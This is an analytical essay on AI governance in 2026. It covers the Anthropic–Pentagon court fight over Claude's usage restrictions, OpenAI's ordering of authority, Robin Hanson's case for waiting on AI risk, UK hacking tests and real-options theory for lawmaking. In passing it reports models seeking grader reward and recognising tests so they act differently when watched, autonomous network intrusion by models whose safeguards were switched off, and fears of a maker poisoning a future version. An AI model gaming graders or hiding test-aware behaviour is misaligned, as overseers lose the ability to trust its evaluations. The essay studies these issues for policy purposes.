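Even if a model obeys perfectly, people can disagree about whom it should obey. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in court over the consequences of such a disagreement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario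 Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the designation under two statutes. Meanwhile, the armed forces relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive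 measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. She found it undisputed that once the military was using a model, Anthropic could not access it, change it or switch it off. The company could not see the military's prompts, the Pentagon tested every new version before using it, and the limits on military use existed only in the contract. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but later argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin saw no basis for that fear and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

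On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute at issue covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the contract talks failed, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports.

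The different wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict, but the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The refusals Lin considered had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the overseas operation.

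The appeals court treated a maker's continuing influence over its model as a risk, whatever the maker's motives. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with deceptive subversion. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a supplier that openly enforced a restriction the Pentagon thought unreasonable would certainly count as manipulating its product.

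Henderson has the stronger argument about the consequences. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could be a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority deferred to the Pentagon on national security, which leaves officials wide discretion over whom to exclude.

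The judges also conflated the technical and legal questions. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both descriptions fit Claude and all its competitors. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

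The Pentagon has a serious argument that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government. Armies don't want to depend on a weapon whose manufacturer may object to its use during a war. The argument is much weaker when the manufacturer has no access to the weapon after delivery.

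On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

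Neither court decided whether the government may order a company to retrain a model, and Hegseth has not carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. For now Anthropic decides how to train Claude, but the Pentagon has more leverage because it decides what to buy. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's order of authority

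A developer also has to teach its model whom to obey. OpenAI's Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says the document's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI's boundaries therefore take priority over its customers' instructions. Those instructions carry great weight but are not quite final, because the company wants more capable models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

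OpenAI wrote this ranking and can change it. A government that buys the model has whatever rank OpenAI gives it, unless a contract or law sets a different one. The emphasis on the model's judgement may worry a customer like the Pentagon, since a model that interprets its instructions is harder to predict than one that follows them literally.

A developer's ranking of whose instructions come first can survive in copies that the developer no longer controls. When Højmark and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please particular parties, their earlier versions often reverted to OpenAI's hierarchy, putting company policy above users' requests. They thought more varied training could probably overcome this. Until someone does that work, a business that downloads a Chinese model may find that it still follows its maker's preferences.

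### Why ownership matters more when models obey

Suppose a system does what its controller intends with probability *d*, and otherwise does something nobody chose. Let *V* be the value to society of what the controller intends, and *U* the value of the unintended result. The expected value is *dV* + (1 − *d*)*U*. The expected value under a good controller exceeds that under a bad one by *d* times the difference between their values of *V*, so the gap grows as the system becomes easier to direct. The following figures are illustrative and assume that *V* is 100 for the good controller and −100 for the bad one, and that *U* is −50.

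| Probability that the system does as intended | Good controller | Bad controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 92.5 | −97.5 | 190 |
| 0.20 | −20 | −60 | 40 |

Better directability worsens the result under the bad controller from −60 to −97.5. Research that makes models obey their owners therefore benefits everyone else only if the owners are tolerable. With a system that is hard to direct, even the good controller's result is negative, and society would do better if nobody ran the system.

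The formula leaves out differences in caution. A careful owner can decline to release an unreliable model, as OpenAI did, while a reckless one may release it anyway. So it still matters who owns models that are hard to direct, but the owner's caution matters more than the owner's aims.

If models become highly directable, lawmakers should concentrate on the people who give the orders. They could require developers to record who can change a model's training, have more than one person approve each change, and let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties. They would also have to decide what the state may do with such a model. Under a contract for "all lawful uses", only the law limits how the government uses a model, and a supplier's refusal to accept those terms protects citizens only until the government finds another supplier. Anthropic's two restrictions would be more secure in a statute,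 which would apply to every model the government used.

If models remain hard to direct, regulation has to deal with the systems themselves. It could require tests before release, limit how much a model may do without supervision, and ensure that somebody can shut it down. These rules should apply equally to a company, a ministry and an international consortium, because government ownership does not make a model safer if its owner cannot direct it. The two unknowns, ownership and control, give four possible futures, and lawmakers in 2026 cannot be sure which one to expect.

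### Evidence that would narrow the uncertainty

The most useful technical evidence would come from repeating the reward-seeking test on several generations of released models after their safety training. If more capable generations showed a weaker preference for the grader, owners could be more confident of directing them. Outsiders cannot easily run this test on closed models, because they would need permission to retrain copies and access to snapshots from the developer's training runs. A law could require developers to provide both.

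Ordinary behavioural tests reveal less, because some models recognise them. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where it never mentioned grading.

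The full appeals court could narrow the September ruling, or Congress could amend the statute to specify whether an openly declared restriction counts as a supply-chain risk. Independent engineers could check whether a maker can access a model that the military is already using, which would settle the fear that it could interfere during an operation. They would find it harder to rule out a hidden change in the next version. The Pentagon can test each version before using it, but it would need tests that the model could not recognise as tests.

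## Robin Hanson's case for waiting, and the replies

A government that cannot yet tell whether owners will be able to direct their AI systems could wait until it can. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for waiting, although he was writing about research and planning rather than law. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve considerable effort at some point, but he doubts that the effort is worth making long before anyone knows what the systems will look like. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) rests on six premises:

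1. AI will arrive gradually. Many competing suppliers will sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and abilities will not grow faster than customers can put them to use.
2. AI will harm people mainly through the roles it takes over, such as employer or landlord, and competition will limit the harm, because people can switch to another employer or landlord.
3. Owners already cope with managers and generals who stop answering to them, and losing a firm or an army to an AI is not much worse than losing it to a group of people.
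4. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with a car or a nuclear plant, liability insurance can cover their losses.
5. People have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it does concrete tasks, so plans made long before then are worth little.
6. Money invested now will pay for more analysis later. For illustration, $1 million that earned 5% a year would grow to about $2.7 million in 20 years.

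The case for waiting depends most on advanced AI arriving gradually. If one organisation's system suddenly became far more capable than all others, rivals could not restrain it, its owners could not cut off its supplies in time, and no insurer could pay for the damage. People would still learn best from concrete systems, but they would have no time to learn, and the money they had invested would come too late to help.

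Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that the argument for early work was "perfectly plausible" if AI appears all at once in one place and nobody can influence it afterwards (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). He thought that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others overestimated how likely that scenario was, and he was puzzled that many people who rejected it still wanted to start work early.

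### How uneven progress is

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances account for most of it. He told AI Impacts that innovation is mostly an accumulation of small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. In academic research, the most cited papers receive a small share of all citations, and this pattern is much the same in every field. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, looked like a lump. But he recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date but about as strong as expected for its computing power.

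He also explained why lumpiness matters for timing. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about 1 in 200, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on many small advances, it might come 10% sooner or later than expected, but it will certainly not come next year.

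A simple model reproduces these figures. If AI requires *n* advances that arrive one after another at random, at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the arrival time is the average wait divided by √*n*. With one advance and an average wait of 200 years, the standard deviation is 200 years and the chance of arrival within 20 years is about 9.5%. With 100 advances and the same average wait, the standard deviation is 20 years and the chance is practically zero. Smooth progress therefore makes the date easier to predict, but not necessarily distant. If research went ten times faster, the same 100 advances would take an average of 20 years, with a standard deviation of two years.

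Separately, Hanson estimated in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that the length of software task a model can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Hanson told AI Impacts that he had no objection to early work on control if one assumed that known techniques would produce broad human-level AI within 20 years. Someone who accepts his reasoning but expects AI much sooner than he did should therefore reject his advice to wait.

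Hanson wanted some people to keep studying the subject in the meantime, because somebody always has to ask whether it is time for serious work. He thought between ten and a hundred people might be enough for the abstract work. He granted that rival states may sometimes do better by signing a treaty not to build a weapon, but he was mostly sceptical that AI would require such agreements ahead of time. He expected visible warnings of most problems, because things usually go wrong on a small scale first, as they do with cars. He suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system to show when serious work should begin. It might use his data on automation in about 800 American job categories. The factors that predicted which jobs were automated had hardly changed in 20 years, so a break in the pattern might be a warning.

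### Gradual progress can still be dangerous

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied to the interview within weeks, in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). The critic thought that chances to make important decisions were already passing, because current research would affect which kind of AI developers eventually built, and some kinds would be harder to make safe than others. Countries might agree fairly easily to abandon a dangerous line of research that was decades from success, but they would have little hope of stopping everyone from running working code already on the internet.

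The critic also rejected the argument from citations, because citations are as widely spread in mathematics as in other fields, yet Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture came suddenly in 2002, after a century in which nobody knew how close a proof was. This is a good objection to using citations as a measure of surprise, but it does not show that AI will advance as suddenly. Perelman's proof also gave him no power over other mathematicians.

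Safety research could fall behind even if AI progresses without surprises. If developers take *N* years to build very capable AI and researchers need *N* + 5 years to learn how to control it, there will be five dangerous years. People could see the faults clearly, as Hanson expected, and still not know how to repair them. The critic imagined a decade or two of worsening accidents, in which engineers tried one remedy after another, but each either failed or made the systems less useful. Some countries would regulate, while others would hope that a more capable system would understand people better and behave well.

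An early start closes that gap only if early work shortens the later work. Hanson doubted that it would, and compared early work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. The critic agreed that most of the work would come later but listed questions that researchers could already study, such as how to make systems trained by reinforcement learning safe. Whoever was right in 2019, researchers now have concrete systems to examine, and Højmark and colleagues have tested one of them, OpenAI's o3, for reward-seeking. Hanson's premise about learning from concrete tasks has therefore become a reason to work on control now, at least for systems that resemble today's.

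Other critics object to the assumption that AI systems will behave much like the people they replace. A system trained to do an accountant's job may pursue different goals from an accountant. Courts and police can restrain people partly because offenders are weaker than the state, and laws might not protect anyone if AI systems held most of the military and economic power. A defender of Hanson can answer that AI systems would compete with each other and have no more reason to unite against humanity than clever people have to unite against everyone else. This answer is fairly convincing for systems with different makers and owners, but less so for thousands of copies of one model.

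Hanson also argues that people who fear that AI will transform human values should worry about change in general, since values have always drifted from one generation to the next. His critics reply that if drift could make the future worthless, people have a reason to guide the drift with or without AI. This disagreement is about how much people today should control the future, and it does little to help a lawmaker decide when to regulate.

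*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months, compared with every 15 years now. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold between one annual budget and the next. A ten-year transition might seem gradual to an investor but still be too short for a legislature that needs several years to pass and enforce a major law.

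### Failures that insurance cannot cover

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different AI system, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10 million. An insurer can expect about ten failures a year, costing $100 million in total, and reserves of $200 million will almost always be enough. Now suppose all 1,000 companies run the same model, and a hidden fault has a 1% chance per year of affecting every copy at once. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but it comes as a single $10 billion loss about once a century, and the insurer's reserves would cover 2% of it.

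Since a few companies supply most of the leading models, the second case is more realistic for many kinds of failure. Hanson's example of a nuclear plant also suggests the limits of insurance. Congress capped the liability of American nuclear operators in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurance also cannot compensate people for a disaster that kills them or destroys the courts and banks they would need to collect payment.

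### The hacking tests of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy's designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. No model had completed AISI's older test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

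GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

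The test exaggerates the unevenness of progress because a model must get every stage right to succeed, so going from no successes to nothing but successes is weaker evidence than it seems of the kind of jump Hanson thought unlikely. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that completes each with a probability of 90% will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time, and one that completes each with a probability of 99% will finish about 72% of the time. Tests that consist of many separate challenges show a large but less dramatic improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. On easy ones it rose from 14% to 63%, and neither model solved any of the most difficult.

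Hanson could reasonably describe this as rapid improvement without a fundamental breakthrough. But that distinction matters little to the owner of a network, because even smooth improvement, from getting through 90% of the steps in an attack to 99%, can take an attacker from usually failing to usually getting in.

The tests give some support to his expectation that suppliers will stay closely matched. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Claude Mythos Preview's, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Whether open-weight models will keep up is less clear. AISI found that they trailed the frontier in hacking by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months, but cautioned that they might not match the more recent jumps. So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

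### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best recent evidence for gradual progress comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated parts of the work. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Hanson liked a similar explanation of AlphaGo. Google's explanation counts against a sudden breakthrough in method, but a company that can exceed the trend by spending more can still surprise a regulator.

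Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, gave a different impression in November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's growing contribution has kept research at a steady rate when it would otherwise have slowed down.

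METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

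Researchers also disagree about how far the automation of research has gone. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test. Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers expect rapid acceleration while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

A doubled rate of progress is far from the overnight leap Yudkowsky feared, and it would not by itself refute Hanson. It would matter more if only one company doubled its rate. If that company started level with a rival, after twelve months it would be a year ahead at the rival's rate of progress, and the competition Hanson relies on would weaken. The evidence at the end of 2026 favours fast progress in many steps over a single leap, but it does not show that the leading companies will stay close together.

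### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly. They still expect its effects to arrive slowly, because they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. The paper describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

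Hanson expected abilities to grow no faster than customers could use them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan allow abilities to run well ahead of their use, so their view fits the technical progress of 2026 better than his does. Their view is most persuasive for work such as running a hospital, where staff must change how they work before a new system helps. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an intruder can easily check whether an attack worked and needs no institutional approval to adopt a better model, while the hospital under attack may take years to replace its old software. Slow institutions therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms.

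They urge governments to reform institutions rather than wait, and they call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows who will own AI. A hospital with secure backups, for example, can restore its records whether the attacker used a company's model, a downloaded copy or a foreign government's system. But backups don't stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, and they may not help much against a system that nobody can shut down.

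### Applying Hanson's argument to law

Hanson's financial reason for waiting is weak when applied to law. A research fund can earn interest until researchers need it, but delaying a law saves only what the government would have spent on drafting and enforcement and what companies would have spent on compliance.

Hanson's doubts about planning without concrete systems apply more strongly to law than to research, because a mistaken statute binds every developer until the legislature repeals it, while a useless theory wastes a few years of a researcher's time. Economists' formal models of waiting are largely about what is lost by making such binding commitments. Hanson also told AI Impacts that premature warnings could lead people to ignore a later, justified one, as he thought had happened with space colonisation. A strict law against a danger that failed to appear could likewise discredit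 the next proposal.

However, insurance and competition depend on law. Bystanders can collect compensation only if somebody is liable and can pay, and companies may not compete for long if the law lets them merge or fix prices. A government that accepted Hanson's argument would still have to decide who is liable when a model causes harm. It might also have to require developers to carry insurance and decide who pays when losses exceed the coverage.

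Hanson's premises also fit an industry of many solvent private companies better than other forms of ownership. In a national project, dissatisfied citizens could not switch to a competitor, and the government that caused the harm would also decide how much compensation to pay. If most people ran open-weight models, there would be plenty of competition but often nobody who could pay damages. Waiting is therefore safest if ordinary companies end up owning AI.

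Even the tracking system Hanson suggested would probably need a law. His data on jobs would not have given warning of the hacking results, because models could learn to break into networks without first changing anyone's job. A better warning might come from developers' measurements of how much AI speeds up their research. A law could require developers to give these measurements to a regulator unredacted, while leaving them free to choose what to build.

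A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. According to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Governments could build those tools before deciding whether to slow anything down. If they waited for a warning to start, the systems they wanted to slow would keep improving while they built the tools.

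## What a lawmaker gains by waiting

A legislature that waits may avoid paying for a law that turns out to be useless. Economists can estimate the value of waiting with models they first developed for land and factories. In these models, a project's owner can act now or decide later with better information, and a project that looks worthwhile today may be worth even more if the owner postpones it.

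### Land and factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that its owner can develop in the first of two periods, develop in the second, or leave alone. Development is irreversible. The owner does not know at first how much people will value the land in its natural state, but will find out before the second period.

Suppose that in the second period a dam would be worth 60, and the wild valley it would flood would be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. An owner who had to decide today would compare 60 with the valley's average value of 50 and build the dam. An owner who could wait would build only if the valley proved worthless, and so would get an average of 80, which is 20 more than the dam is worth. Learning before choosing is therefore worth 20. In general, this value is E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),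 where *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the second-period benefits without and with development and E means the average over possible futures. It is never negative, because an owner can always ignore the new information, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk. The OECD calls it quasi-option value, the value of what one learns by putting off an irreversible commitment.

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to companies. In one of their models, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The construction cost is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it if it changes its mind. Suppose the factory costs $1,000, a widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today. The factory therefore passes the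 usual net present value test, which is that the expected benefits, discounted to today's money, exceed the costs.

A firm that waited a year would build only if the price rose. The factory would then be worth $1,650 and bring a profit of $650, or about $591 in today's money. The price rises half the time, so waiting is worth about $295, nearly three times the $100 the firm would expect from building at once.

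Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two models are closely related. Being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A legislature that waits may learn nothing useful, or may no longer be able to act on what it learns.

### Laws as investments

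In 2004 Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei applied this theory to lawmaking. In their basic model, adopting a law is like buying a productive asset. The legislature bears the cost at the start, and society receives the benefits over time. Nobody can recover the full cost if the law fails or becomes obsolete. The benefits are uncertain, and the legislature can usually postpone the decision, although it then gives up whatever the law would have done in the meantime. A bill can be worth more if it is passed next year, even when its net present value is already positive, which is what politicians like to show when they defend a bill.

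According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. The cost of making the law is sunk.
2. The circumstances the law has to deal with are becoming more certain.
3. The value of the law is rising over time.
4. Its immediate and short-term benefits are small.

A licensing law for AI laboratories meets some of these conditions better than others. Much of what is spent on it could not be recovered, including the legislature's time and the companies' spending on compliance, though a regulator's staff could move to other work. The law would probably become more valuable as the systems became more capable. It is much less clear whether ownership is becoming more certain, because a president or a court could change it suddenly. People who want to regulate now and people who want to wait disagree mainly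 about how large the early benefits would be.

Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extended the model to cases where lawmakers learn something by putting the law into effect immediately, and to cases where politicians care more about some periods than others. In *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (2009), Obidzinski added that a less precise law calls for a shorter delay.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the theory to argue against new AI bills. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he wrote that when law falls further behind technology, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise, because a regulator who holds back can still act later. He also counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

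Existing law reduces what a new statute would add in its first years, but consumer protection, product recalls and licences all work best against a company that sells something. Rinehart also wrote that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. If he is right, lawmakers have a reason to make developers report what they find.

In 2023 the White House budget office proposed that agencies consider real options analysis in some situations, such as rules on exhaustible resources or endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argues that agencies should use it extensively, because almost any regulation is difficult to undo. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations had never been updated. Some of those rules may have gone unchanged because they worked, so the figure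 is weaker evidence of this difficulty than it looks.

Under the theory, the step to delay is the one that is harder to reverse, which need not be the law. Livermore (2013) applied this to offshore oil, arguing that the US government ignored option value both in its cost-benefit analysis and in its system for auctioning leases. A government that leaves a site undrilled can still lease it later, once it knows more about the risks, whereas an oil spill is irreversible. In its draft, the budget office likewise warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm. By this reasoning, the case for delaying a laboratory's decision to publish its model weights is stronger than the case for delaying a statute.

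### A licence for private laboratories

Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing rule that works only for private laboratories. The numbers here are illustrative, in arbitrary units and without discounting. The rule costs 40, which cannot be recovered, and yields 10 in the first period. In the second period it yields 100 if the laboratories are still private and 0 if the state has taken them over. Each outcome has a probability of one half, and by the second period everyone knows which has happened.

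Adopting the rule now is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20, so it passes the usual test. A legislature that waits adopts the rule only if the laboratories remain private, which is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30. Waiting gives up the first-period benefit of 10, but it has a 50% chance of saving the 40 that the legislature would have spent on a useless rule, for an expected saving of 20. The net gain from waiting is therefore 20 − 10 = 10.

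The second-period benefit of 100 doesn't affect this comparison, because both strategies produce it whenever the laboratories stay private. Waiting is better if the chance of a takeover multiplied by the sunk cost exceeds the first-period benefit, which with these numbers means a takeover chance above 25%. Supporters who want the rule adopted in 2026 therefore need a reason other than the good it would do in 2030.

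Waiting is better than acting at once only if the legislature is also likely to learn who will own the AI. If it knew no more in the second period than in the first, it would adopt the rule anyway and get 50 − 40 = 10, half of what it would have got by acting at once. Let *s* be the chance that the question of ownership is settled by the second period. Waiting is then worth 10 + 20*s*, which exceeds the 20 from acting at once only if *s* is more than one half. The 20 that multiplies *s* is Arrow and Fisher's measure, the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the extra value of being able to wait at all, which is 30 − 20 = 10 when *s* = 1. The two measures differ by the first-period benefit that the legislature gives up by waiting.

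A legislature may lose the power to regulate while it waits. A court could take that power away, a new majority could refuse to use it, or the companies could become too influential to confront. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth 30(1 − *q*), and acting now is better when *q* exceeds 1/3. This comparison, unlike the earlier one, depends on how much good the rule would do later, because a legislature that has lost its power loses all of that benefit.

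The laboratories may also cause harm before the rule arrives. Suppose that *q* is zero and that only the rule would prevent an expected harm of *H* in the first period. Waiting is then worth 30 − *H*, so acting now is better when *H* exceeds 10. If there is also a 20% chance of losing the power to regulate, waiting is worth 24 − *H*, and *H* only has to exceed 4 for acting now to be better.

A different design could also make adopting the rule now better than waiting. This would be true if the rule were still worth more than 20 after a takeover, perhaps because its security standards also applied to government laboratories, or if repeal recovered more than 20 of the original 40. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, whom the Center for Growth and Opportunity quotes, concludes that if two easily reversed rules have the same expected benefit, an agency should prefer the one with the more uncertain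 outcome, because it can keep the rule if it succeeds and repeal it if it fails.

The extensions by Parisi, Fon and Ghei can also change the result. If regulators who started early learned enough to raise the second-period benefit from 100 to 130, acting now would be worth 10 + 65 − 40 = 35, compared with 30 for waiting.

Impatience can lead a politician to wait. One who gave second-period results half weight would value acting now at 10 + 25 − 40 = −5 and waiting at 15, because most of the cost comes early and most of the benefit late. But politicians can also win votes merely by passing something. *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver, 2026) models voters who can see whether and when a politician implements a policy before an election, but not how good it is unless it visibly succeeds. A politician facing such voters may choose a date for how it looks to them,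 even if another date would make the policy work better.

### Registration and reporting first

A legislature could also begin with a smaller law. Suppose it requires laboratories to register and report on their systems, at a cost of 5, and that this guarantees it can still regulate later, so *q* falls to zero. It then decides on the licence in the second period. This plan is worth 30 − 5 = 25, compared with 20 from acting now. It is also better than waiting without registration if *q* would otherwise exceed 1/6. But registration alone doesn't prevent early harm, so an immediate licence is better if the expected early harm exceeds 5.

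| Assumptions (illustrative) | Licence now | Wait | Register first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of losing the power to regulate, no early harm | 20 | **30** | 25 |
| 20% risk of losing the power | 20 | 24 | **25** |
| 50% risk of losing the power | 20 | 15 | **25** |
| No such risk, early harm of 8 | 20 | **22** | 17 |
| 20% risk and early harm of 8 | **20** | 16 | 17 |

Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares immediate deployment, waiting and a pilot project, in which a firm tries a system on a small scale. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using the system. A pilot is valuable only because it makes the firm more capable by the time it faces the larger decision. By the same reasoning, a register of AI laboratories is of little use if officials file the reports without learning from them.

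In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They recommend that developers report to the government and publish some safety information, that independent audits follow, and that the law protect employees who reveal serious risks.

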